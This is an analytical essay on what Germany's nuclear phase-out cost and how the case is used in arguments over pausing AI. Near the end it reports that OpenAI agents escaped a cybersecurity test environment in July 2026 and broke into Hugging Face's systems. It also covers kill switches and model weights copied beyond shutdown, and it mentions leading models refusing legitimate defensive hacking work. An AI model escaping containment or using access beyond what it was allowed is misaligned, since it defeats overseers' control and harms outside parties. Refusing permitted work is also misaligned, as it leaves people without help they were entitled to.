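The compensation rate for unused quotas was €33.22 per megawatt-hour, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. At that rate, the payment to Vattenfall covers about 43 TWh, roughly four years of output from a large reactor. The rate was negotiated. In its report to parliament, *Bericht zu TOP 14 für die 109. Sitzung des AfU* (2021), the Bundesministerium für Umwelt noted that there was no agreed method of calculation and that the constitution did not require payment of full value.

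The abrupt reversal of the 2010 extension cost surprisingly little by itself. The claims it created for wasted investment make up only about a twentieth of the settlement. E.ON said in 2016 that it had invested several hundred million euros relying on the 2010 policy, and it received €42.5 million. Nearly all the money compensated the owners for the fixed closing dates, which took away part of what the state had agreed with them a decade earlier. If the coalition had simply restored the 2002 law, it would have owed very little, but the phase-out would have had no certain end date.

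Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, also brought a claim in May 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign energy investors take governments to international arbitration. It asked for €4.7 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*. The case ended with the 2021 settlement, before the arbitrators had decided whether Germany was liable. The settlement's €1.425 billion is the same money as in the table and is a little under a third of the claim. In ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), the arbitrators remarked that the dispute was only about whether owners should receive compensation when a democracy decides to close nuclear plants early, not about whether Germany should have them.

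The refund of the nuclear fuel tax was not compensation for closing reactors, although some accounts add it to the bill, which more than triples the total. Germany levied this tax on reactor fuel from 2011 to 2016. In 2017 the Constitutional Court declared it void because the federal government had no power to levy a tax of that kind, and the treasury returned more than €6 billion plus interest. The companies would have had the same right to a refund if every reactor had stayed open.

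### Estimating a Germany that kept its reactors

Compensation covers only what the reactors' owners could claim, and leaves out the harm to people who breathed smoke from coal plants that ran more because reactors had closed.

The best-known attempt to count those effects is by three economists, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. Comparing Germany before and after would not have worked, because fuel prices, demand and the supply of wind and solar power all changed in those years. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) summarises what they did instead:

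1. Combine hourly records of how power plants ran with data on demand, electricity and fuel prices, and local weather, and use machine learning to predict each plant's output from those conditions.
2. Put the closed reactors' output back, leave renewable output as it really was, and predict again how much every other plant would have produced.
3. Treat the difference between the two predictions as the effect of the closures, and convert it into fuel costs, emissions and deaths, using where each plant stands and how many people live near it.

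The closures removed an average of 53 TWh of nuclear output a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 TWh more, covering just over half the gap, and the rest came mainly from imports, gas and lignite. Net imports were 37% higher and wholesale prices about 4% higher than they would have been without the closures. The additional air pollution killed roughly 1,100 people a year in Germany. This estimate is calculated from the known relation between pollution and mortality, so individual victims cannot be identified, and it excludes deaths in neighbouring countries.

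The working paper put the total social cost at about $12 billion a year, made up of $1.6 billion in extra production costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage (36 million tonnes of CO2 at $50 a tonne) and $8.7 billion for 1,100 deaths, which the economists valued at $7.9 million each. Halving that value brings the total below $8 billion. The number of deaths is more informative than the total because it does not depend on the value placed on a life.

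The peer-reviewed version of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) puts the cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, replacing an earlier estimate of $12 billion that still circulates. Exchange rates explain little of the difference, as $12 billion was worth nearly €11 billion in 2019. The top of the new range is about a quarter below the old estimate, and the bottom is more than two thirds below it. Both versions find that most of the cost comes from air pollution and that the costs far exceed the benefits.

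### Why two death tolls differ fourfold

Two more recent estimates share two authors but look irreconcilable. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint by Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), attributed 230 million tonnes of CO2 and 5,800 deaths to the phase-out. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026) for the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute, put the figures at 950 million tonnes and more than 24,000 deaths.

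The longer period explains part of the difference. An earlier edition of the campaign report, WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, covered the period to the end of 2023 and gave 730 million tonnes and 19,200 deaths, so the next 27 months added about 220 million tonnes. The remaining gap is 500 million tonnes.

The rest of the difference between the three estimates comes from the amount of coal power attributed to the phase-out, not from different assumptions about fuel. All three imply about 25 or 26 deaths per million tonnes of CO2, so they must be based on much the same fuel mix, nearly all coal.

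The 2026 report counts every shortfall from 2010 nuclear output, about 133 TWh, as a loss. These losses add up to 800 TWh by the end of 2023. With 2015 output as the baseline, the same yearly figures give a loss of only about 234 TWh. Applying the report's own factors to that loss gives about 215 million tonnes and 5,600 deaths, very close to the preprint's figures. Other choices could produce a similar total, but the baseline alone is enough to explain most of the gap.

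A fixed 2010 baseline is hard to defend as a measure of what Fukushima changed, because it assumes that all 17 reactors would have run at their 2010 level until 2026. The 2002 law would have closed almost all of them by then, and even the 2010 extension would have closed several of the oldest. The baseline makes more sense for judging the entire phase-out since 2000, but then the calculation should also include the cost of maintaining forty-year-old reactors.

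The other weak point is the assumption that coal replaced 98% of the lost output until 2023. Jarvis and colleagues found that a much more mixed set of sources replaced it, and their results imply about 0.68 million tonnes of CO2 per lost TWh, compared with 0.92 in the campaign report. For 2023, the assumption attributes about 124 TWh of coal power to the phase-out, which is roughly all the power Germany's coal plants produced that year. Under the report's sulphur factor, the additional sulphur pollution in 2023 would exceed Germany's total recorded sulphur emissions. That factor is not used directly to calculate the death toll, but it suggests that the report describes much dirtier plants than Germany's.

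The two death tolls nearly agree for the early years. The campaign report's figures imply about 7,500 deaths from 2011 to 2017, and an estimate of 1,100 a year gives almost the same number for that period. The report's total is so high because of the later years, when the most reactors had closed and its baseline is least plausible.

The report also values the 950 million tonnes at €78 each, the European carbon price of September 2025, for a total of €74 billion. German power companies never paid that much, because an emission allowance cost less than €10 for most of the 2010s. The money companies do pay for allowances goes mostly to governments, so it is not a loss to society in the way that a death or burnt fuel is.

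### The €600 billion claim

The largest estimate of savings in the debate comes from Jan Emblemsvåg, a Norwegian engineering professor. He argued in 2024 that Germany would have spent about €600 billion less on its energy transition if it had kept its existing reactors instead of pushing for renewables, and €332 billion less if it had also built new reactors.

*Critical response to the scientific article*, by Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues at three Fraunhofer institutes, replies that Emblemsvåg's estimate counts much of the money twice. Emblemsvåg took the €387 billion that owners of wind and solar plants had spent from 2002 to 2022 and added the €309 billion they had received in subsidies. But the subsidies helped to pay for the plants. The Fraunhofer group gives the example of a student who pays €300 a month for a car, €200 of which comes from parents. Emblemsvåg's method would put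 the cost of the car at €500 a month.

The objection is right. Taking out €309 billion leaves roughly €290 billion of the first claim and €23 billion of the second, before any other corrections. The Fraunhofer researchers think more are needed, including to wind investment for 2002, which looks about four times too high. More fundamentally, Emblemsvåg compared nuclear power with the whole German renewables programme. Germany began that programme before it closed any reactors under the phase-out law and could have pursued it with the reactors running, so most of its cost is not a cost of the exit.

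### Was it over-precaution?

The exit was over-precaution if it cost more than the expected harm it avoided. Based on the evidence from 2011 to 2017, that seems likely to me for the early closures, though not as overwhelmingly as the $12 billion figure suggested.

 The verdict rests on two assumptions, about renewables and about accidents.

Jarvis and colleagues assumed that renewable output would have been the same if the reactors had stayed open. That assumption overstates the harm from the closures if the exit itself spurred Germany to build more wind and solar power. It may have done so to some extent. The same parties promoted both policies, and cheap nuclear power would have lowered wholesale prices, which would have raised the subsidy consumers paid for each unit of renewable power and might have led to earlier cuts to that subsidy. But a law passed in 2000 guaranteed investors a fixed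 price for renewable power whether or not the reactors ran, and the coalition that extended reactor lifetimes in 2010 also planned a rapid expansion of renewables. Renewable output grew by roughly 110 TWh between 2010 and 2017. About half of that growth would have had to depend on the exit to cancel the effect of the closures, which seems unlikely.

Gawel and Strunz, in *Why Germany’s decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics*, defend the exit on longer-term grounds, arguing that replacing both fossil fuels and nuclear power with renewables is feasible and economically sensible. They may be right about the long-term goal, but the deaths came from closing working reactors before coal plants.

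The cost of accidents is harder to estimate. The Toulouse summary uses about $3 per megawatt-hour for accident risk and waste together, so the benefit of generating 53 TWh less nuclear power is under $200 million a year. That benefit would have to be around twenty times larger for the closures to break even at €3 billion, the bottom of the published cost range.

If a severe accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, avoiding it would justify spending €3 billion a year if the closed reactors together had a 1 in 170 chance of such an accident each year, and €8 billion if the chance were about 1 in 60. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 700 years. The risk would have to be four to eleven times higher to justify the closures. They come close to being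 justified only at the lowest cost estimate and with an accident costing €2 trillion, which is extreme but not absurd for a densely populated country. This calculation would not persuade the members of the Ethics Commission who refused to multiply probability by damage, but they would need some other way to weigh the deaths from coal.

Since the last three reactors closed in 2023, Germany has fared better than critics of the exit predicted. Coal-fired output fell by roughly two fifths between 2022 and 2024. Average wholesale prices dropped from about €235 per megawatt-hour in 2022 to about €80 in 2024, before rising to nearly €90 in 2025. Germany also went from being a net exporter of electricity to a clear net importer. Most of this had little to do with the reactors. Gas became cheaper after the crisis of 2022, industry used less power, renewables grew, and French reactors recovered from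 a bad year. The three German plants could have supplied over 30 TWh a year, which would have cut coal use further or reduced imports.

In December 2026, Robert Habeck, who oversaw the final closures as economics minister, conceded to the newspaper *Bild* that Germany would have had even more low-cost electricity with the three reactors running (Lassen 2026, *Tidligere tysk minister indrømmer*). But he said that prices would have been lower only by a single-digit percentage and that the economy would not be in a wholly different position. He would not say plainly whether the closure had been a mistake. Habeck had reason to give a low figure in defense of his record, but his figure is consistent with the 4% that Jarvis and colleagues estimated for the earlier, larger round of closures.

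## How the case is used in arguments about AI

Both sides of the debate over restricting AI cite the history of nuclear power. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, published a case study of it on 30 March 2023, sixteen days before the last German reactors closed. *Resisted Technological Temptation* is part of an AI Impacts series on technologies that someone could have profited from but left alone. Heninger concluded that politics can determine whether a country uses a technology, that politicians and the public can react decisively to an accident without thinking the reaction through, and that accumulated regulations can stop an industry without a ban. People who want to slow AI down tend to cite the first conclusion, while their opponents tend to cite the one about regulations.

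### Can a society give up a valuable technology?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, doubts that such refusals last. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he argues that powerful technologies spread by default. He is mainly describing general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. The Ottoman Empire resisted printing until 1727 and Japan shut itself off for almost 300 years, but both gave way. Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they are so hard to build.

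Heninger's evidence is that countries with access to much the same reactors made very different choices. France embraced nuclear power. The United States kept its plants but tightened its safety rules until reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s, and construction almost stopped. Italy closed its plants after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its own after Fukushima.

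Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, argued more broadly in 2022 that people undercount the cases in which states gave up a technology, because an unbuilt technology leaves few traces and later looks as if it could never have worked. Most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, for example, ended without a bomb. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet, and three great powers abandoned radiological weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Maas was cautious about applying this to AI, where some conditions that helped in the past, such as an uncertain payoff with no profitable uses along the way, are weak or missing. He did not argue that restraint was yet the right strategy.

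Most of Maas's examples are things nobody finished building, whereas Germany gave up working, profitable reactors. Germany is therefore better evidence that a society will accept losses to avoid a risk, but weaker evidence that anyone can stop a technology before it exists.

The German case also does little to refute Suleyman, whose claim is about the whole world in the long run. Reactors still run in about thirty other countries, and Germany's own exit was only partial. It imports electricity from France and other neighbours with nuclear plants. The phase-out law also did not apply to the uranium enrichment plant at Gronau or the fuel factory at Lingen, which went on supplying reactors abroad after April 2023.

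By late 2026, only Germany and Lithuania had closed all their power reactors and had no active plans to restart or replace them. Lithuania closed its only plant, which had Chernobyl-type reactors, because the European Union made this a condition of membership. Germany is therefore the only country that completed an exit by its own choice and has kept to it. Most other decisions to leave nuclear power have been weakened or abandoned.

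| Country | Decision to leave | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Closed its last plant in 1990 after a referendum | Parliament has passed a law to begin overturning the ban |
| Kazakhstan | Closed its only plant in 1999 | Government has approved at least three new plants |
| Taiwan | Closed its last reactor in May 2025 | President plans to restart two plants |
| Belgium | Passed a phase-out law in 2003 | Repealed the law in May 2025 |
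| Sweden | Decided in 1980 to finish by 2010 | Dropped the phase-out in 2009 and now plans new reactors |
| Switzerland | Decided in 2011 not to replace its reactors | Parliament has voted to lift the ban on new ones; a referendum is pending |
| Spain | Scheduled closures from 2027 to 2035 | In doubt since the government lost the 2026 election |

Someone who wants a permanent ban on advanced AI should find the table worrying, but someone who wants a pause of a few decades to make AI safe could count Italy as a success, because it has gone without nuclear power for 36 years.

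Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had himself taken part in AI protests, tried in 2023 to estimate how much protest contributes to such decisions. For the German phase-out of 2011 to 2023, he put the effect at 10 to 30 percentage points, defined as:

effect of protest = probability of the phase-out with protests − probability without them

Harrison spent only a few hours reading about each of his cases and said he was not certain of his interpretations. He originally measured the effect of protests by subtracting the probability of a phase-out without them from 100%. A reader objected that this exaggerates the effect, since it treats the phase-out as certain once people had protested, just because it happened. Harrison then changed the definition.

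Another reader doubted the comparison with AI, arguing that none of the industries in the study could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and that governments did not see them as uniquely important to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that Germany's reactor owners lost their lifetime extension even though it was worth about €73 billion in extra profit. But the owners had agreed to a phase-out in 2000 and held the extension for less than five months, so they lost a recent windfall rather than the basis of their business.

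The estimate is also hard to interpret because it is unclear which protests it covers. Merkel announced the moratorium three days after the earthquake and might well have done so without that month's demonstrations, so their effect could be close to zero. The effect of the whole movement that began at Wyhl in 1975 could be far above 30 points, because without it the Greens might never have entered government and there might have been no phase-out law to return to.

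### Nuclear power as a warning against restricting AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that regulating AI like nuclear power would be fatal to AI. According to Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*, he told an audience in 2023 that the precautionary principle was invented for nuclear power and had served it badly for fifty years. His history is slightly wrong, since West German lawmakers developed the principle in the early 1970s largely to deal with air pollution, which later increased when coal replaced nuclear power.

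The investor Tan, in *Merz Called It a Mistake. Then He Called It Irreversible*, uses Germany as a warning. He contrasts 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of nuclear electricity with 32.72 for brown coal. The two rates do differ that much, but brown coal replaced only a small part of the reactors' output. Jarvis and colleagues estimate 1,100 deaths a year, which works out at about 21 deaths in Germany for each terawatt-hour of lost nuclear output.

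Heninger took his German cost figures from the same economists' 2019 working paper, although they had published a lower total in 2022. Either version supports his general conclusion that Germany was willing to pay billions of dollars a year.

People who want AI to flourish can also draw the opposite practical lesson from nuclear history. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argues that public backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the nuclear industry, and that policymakers should act before a large AI disaster does the same to AI. Andreessen blames the rules rather than the accidents. The dates support him to some extent, since construction costs began rising in many countries in the late 1960s, a decade before Three Mile Island, and Germany started building its last reactors four years before Chernobyl.

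Supporters of a pause on AI need not defend the German decision. Geoffrey Miller, who favours a pause and supports nuclear power, argues that campaigners can learn from the methods of anti-nuclear protesters even if the protesters were wrong about reactors. Heninger, in a later essay, imagines telling someone in 1978 that almost no reactors begun from then on would enter service in the United States until 2023. That person might have expected a nuclear war or an economic collapse, but the cause was regulation, which stifled one industry while the others continued to grow. Heninger thinks a long halt to AI could be similarly undramatic. His argument suggests that a halt need not do great economic harm, but it depends on AI being about as important to growth as other industries are, which many people on both sides deny.

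Whether a pause on AI would be too cautious depends on how large the risk is. Analysts could estimate the rate of severe reactor accidents from decades of operation, but no comparable record exists for AI systems more capable than any yet built. Neither nuclear power's safety record nor the seriousness of fears about AI can establish whether those fears are justified.

### Fukushima and the AI break-in of July 2026

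Heninger describes Fukushima as "vaguely like a warning shot" because it turned opinion against a technology even though its consequences were not that terrible. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation, but that leaves out much of the harm. The authorities moved more than 100,000 people from their homes, and Heninger notes that evacuation caused most of the deaths commonly attributed to the accident. Harrison adds that campaigners need organisations in place before such an event to make use of it. German activists had them, and had already planned the human chain of 12 March 2011 when the earthquake struck.

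In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the breach was the "Three Mile Island for AI" that some security experts had thought would be needed to make politicians act.

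The companies' first reactions were mixed. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pushing for the quick release of the company's latest model. On 28 July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the timeline in *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that considers loss of control over AI the world's most pressing problem. In late August OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was on hold.

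On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Conley (2026) reported in *‘Hit the Brakes’* that progressive politicians responded that Congress should take the lead instead of technology billionaires. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains such models without live internet access.

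The US government had already shown in June that it could force a model offline. Kahn and Forlini report that it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around one model's safeguards, and Anthropic had to disable both for everyone. The government lifted the controls two weeks later. After the break-in, President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying he wanted to keep the American lead over China, according to *Trump rejects AI giants' warnings of existential threat* (2026) from the Russian state outlet RT. His adviser David Sacks told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission.

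The White House settled on a voluntary accord, which Trump announced on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board supervision. Steinbock (2026) objected in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that the accord has no effective means of enforcement. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

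Members of Congress proposed stronger measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI providers to be able to shut down a model in a crisis. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, put the act's maximum fine at around $20 million a day, which a large company could easily afford if the alternative was switching off its model. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

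Germany acted much faster. The Bundestag voted for the exit 111 days after the tsunami. On 9 November, 111 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the main US federal response was still the voluntary accord. The slower response fits Harrison's point about preparation. American campaigners had advocacy groups but no counterpart to the German Greens and no earlier law to restore. Fukushima had also done far more visible damage.

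Chernobyl may be the better comparison. It turned the Social Democrats against nuclear power in 1986, but they did not lead a government again until 1998, and they reached an agreement with the plants' owners only in 2000. If the break-in has a similar effect, the change will appear first in public opinion and party programmes, and five months is too short to judge it. In a YouGov poll in September, half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race.

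The amount of harm does not seem to determine which incidents get attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on AI policy, points out that a hacker used AI systems between December 2025 and February 2026 to attack nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, and that this drew little political reaction. It suggests that the July incident got attention partly because the AI companies stressed its importance.

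In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. The German experience gives her some support, because an accident can make reform politically possible without showing which reform is needed. After a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant in Japan, the clearest difference German reviewers found between their old and new reactors was in protection against aircraft crashes.

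In 2026, people who compare AI with the nuclear industry often want AI companies to operate more like nuclear companies, rather than close. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former OpenAI safety lead called for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before releases. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj describes AI companies as hostages of one another, since one company's recklessness can damage the whole industry or push the others to follow, and recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model. American nuclear companies set up a joint inspection body after Three Mile Island, but it had the backing of a government regulator that could close their plants.

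### Where reactors and AI models differ

A German household gets the same electricity from a coal plant, a wind farm or a French reactor. That made the exit tolerable for consumers, though not for the people who breathed the extra pollution from coal plants. If the most capable AI models were switched off, users could not fully replace them, because nothing else does everything those models do. A pause on developing stronger models would affect users much less, because they could keep using existing ones. It would resemble Germany's 2002 ban on new reactors more than the later closures.

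Enforcement was also easy in Germany because its 17 power reactors in 2011 were all large, licensed and impossible to move. An AI model consists of numerical weights that anyone with access can copy. *We have started losing control of AI* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a prediction that the weights of future AI agents will not be stored in any single place where a human could shut the agents down. A kill switch at a company's data centre would not stop copies running elsewhere.

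A ban on training large new models is more practical than a recall of existing ones, because training the strongest models is easier to control than copying them. Heninger points out that training takes large amounts of expensive hardware, and that only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. Better algorithms could reduce the hardware needed, although he expects them to improve more slowly if a long pause drives money and talent away.

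A pause in AI is much easier to reverse than the German exit. The owners of the German plants have begun dismantling them, so a restart would now take years even if parliament wanted one. OpenAI resumed work after a pause of eleven days. A longer pause would also shrink teams and investment, but the chips and saved models would remain, so each new government or management could restart the work quickly.

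International competition is the difference American officials raise most often. Germany could close its reactors without fearing that France would gain a decisive advantage by keeping its own. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and Williams (2026) argued in December, in *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence*, that competition with China was one reason the United States was still doing too little about the risks. Germany also got much of the safety it wanted by acting alone, since a nuclear accident is most dangerous to people near the plant. A country that stopped developing AI would still be exposed to systems others built.

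Restraint in one country can also send users to foreign suppliers, much as Germany buys electricity from French reactors. Kahn and Forlini report that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself during the July attack, partly because the leading American models refused requests that looked too much like hacking.

The two industries were also at different stages. German power companies had long since stopped building reactors when they signed the phase-out agreement of 2000. AI companies are still expanding, and each has reason to fear that rivals will overtake it if it stops. The German agreement worked partly because it bound all the owners at once. Amodei's appeal for a slower pace suggests that some AI companies might accept limits that apply to everyone, but Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting to form a cartel.

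Germany had used nuclear power for decades when it agreed to phase it out, and it closed its last reactors 23 years later. Many supporters of an AI pause want to stop before anyone builds the systems they fear most. One of Harrison's readers objected that it might be too late to refuse human-level AI once people start using it. Heninger argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, because innovation depends on a few research centres that are hard to rebuild elsewhere, while copying a finished design is much simpler. If he is right, stopping early has a practical advantage that Germany did not have. But the politics would be harder, because German voters could point to Chernobyl and Fukushima, while a successful pause would begin before any comparable AI disaster.
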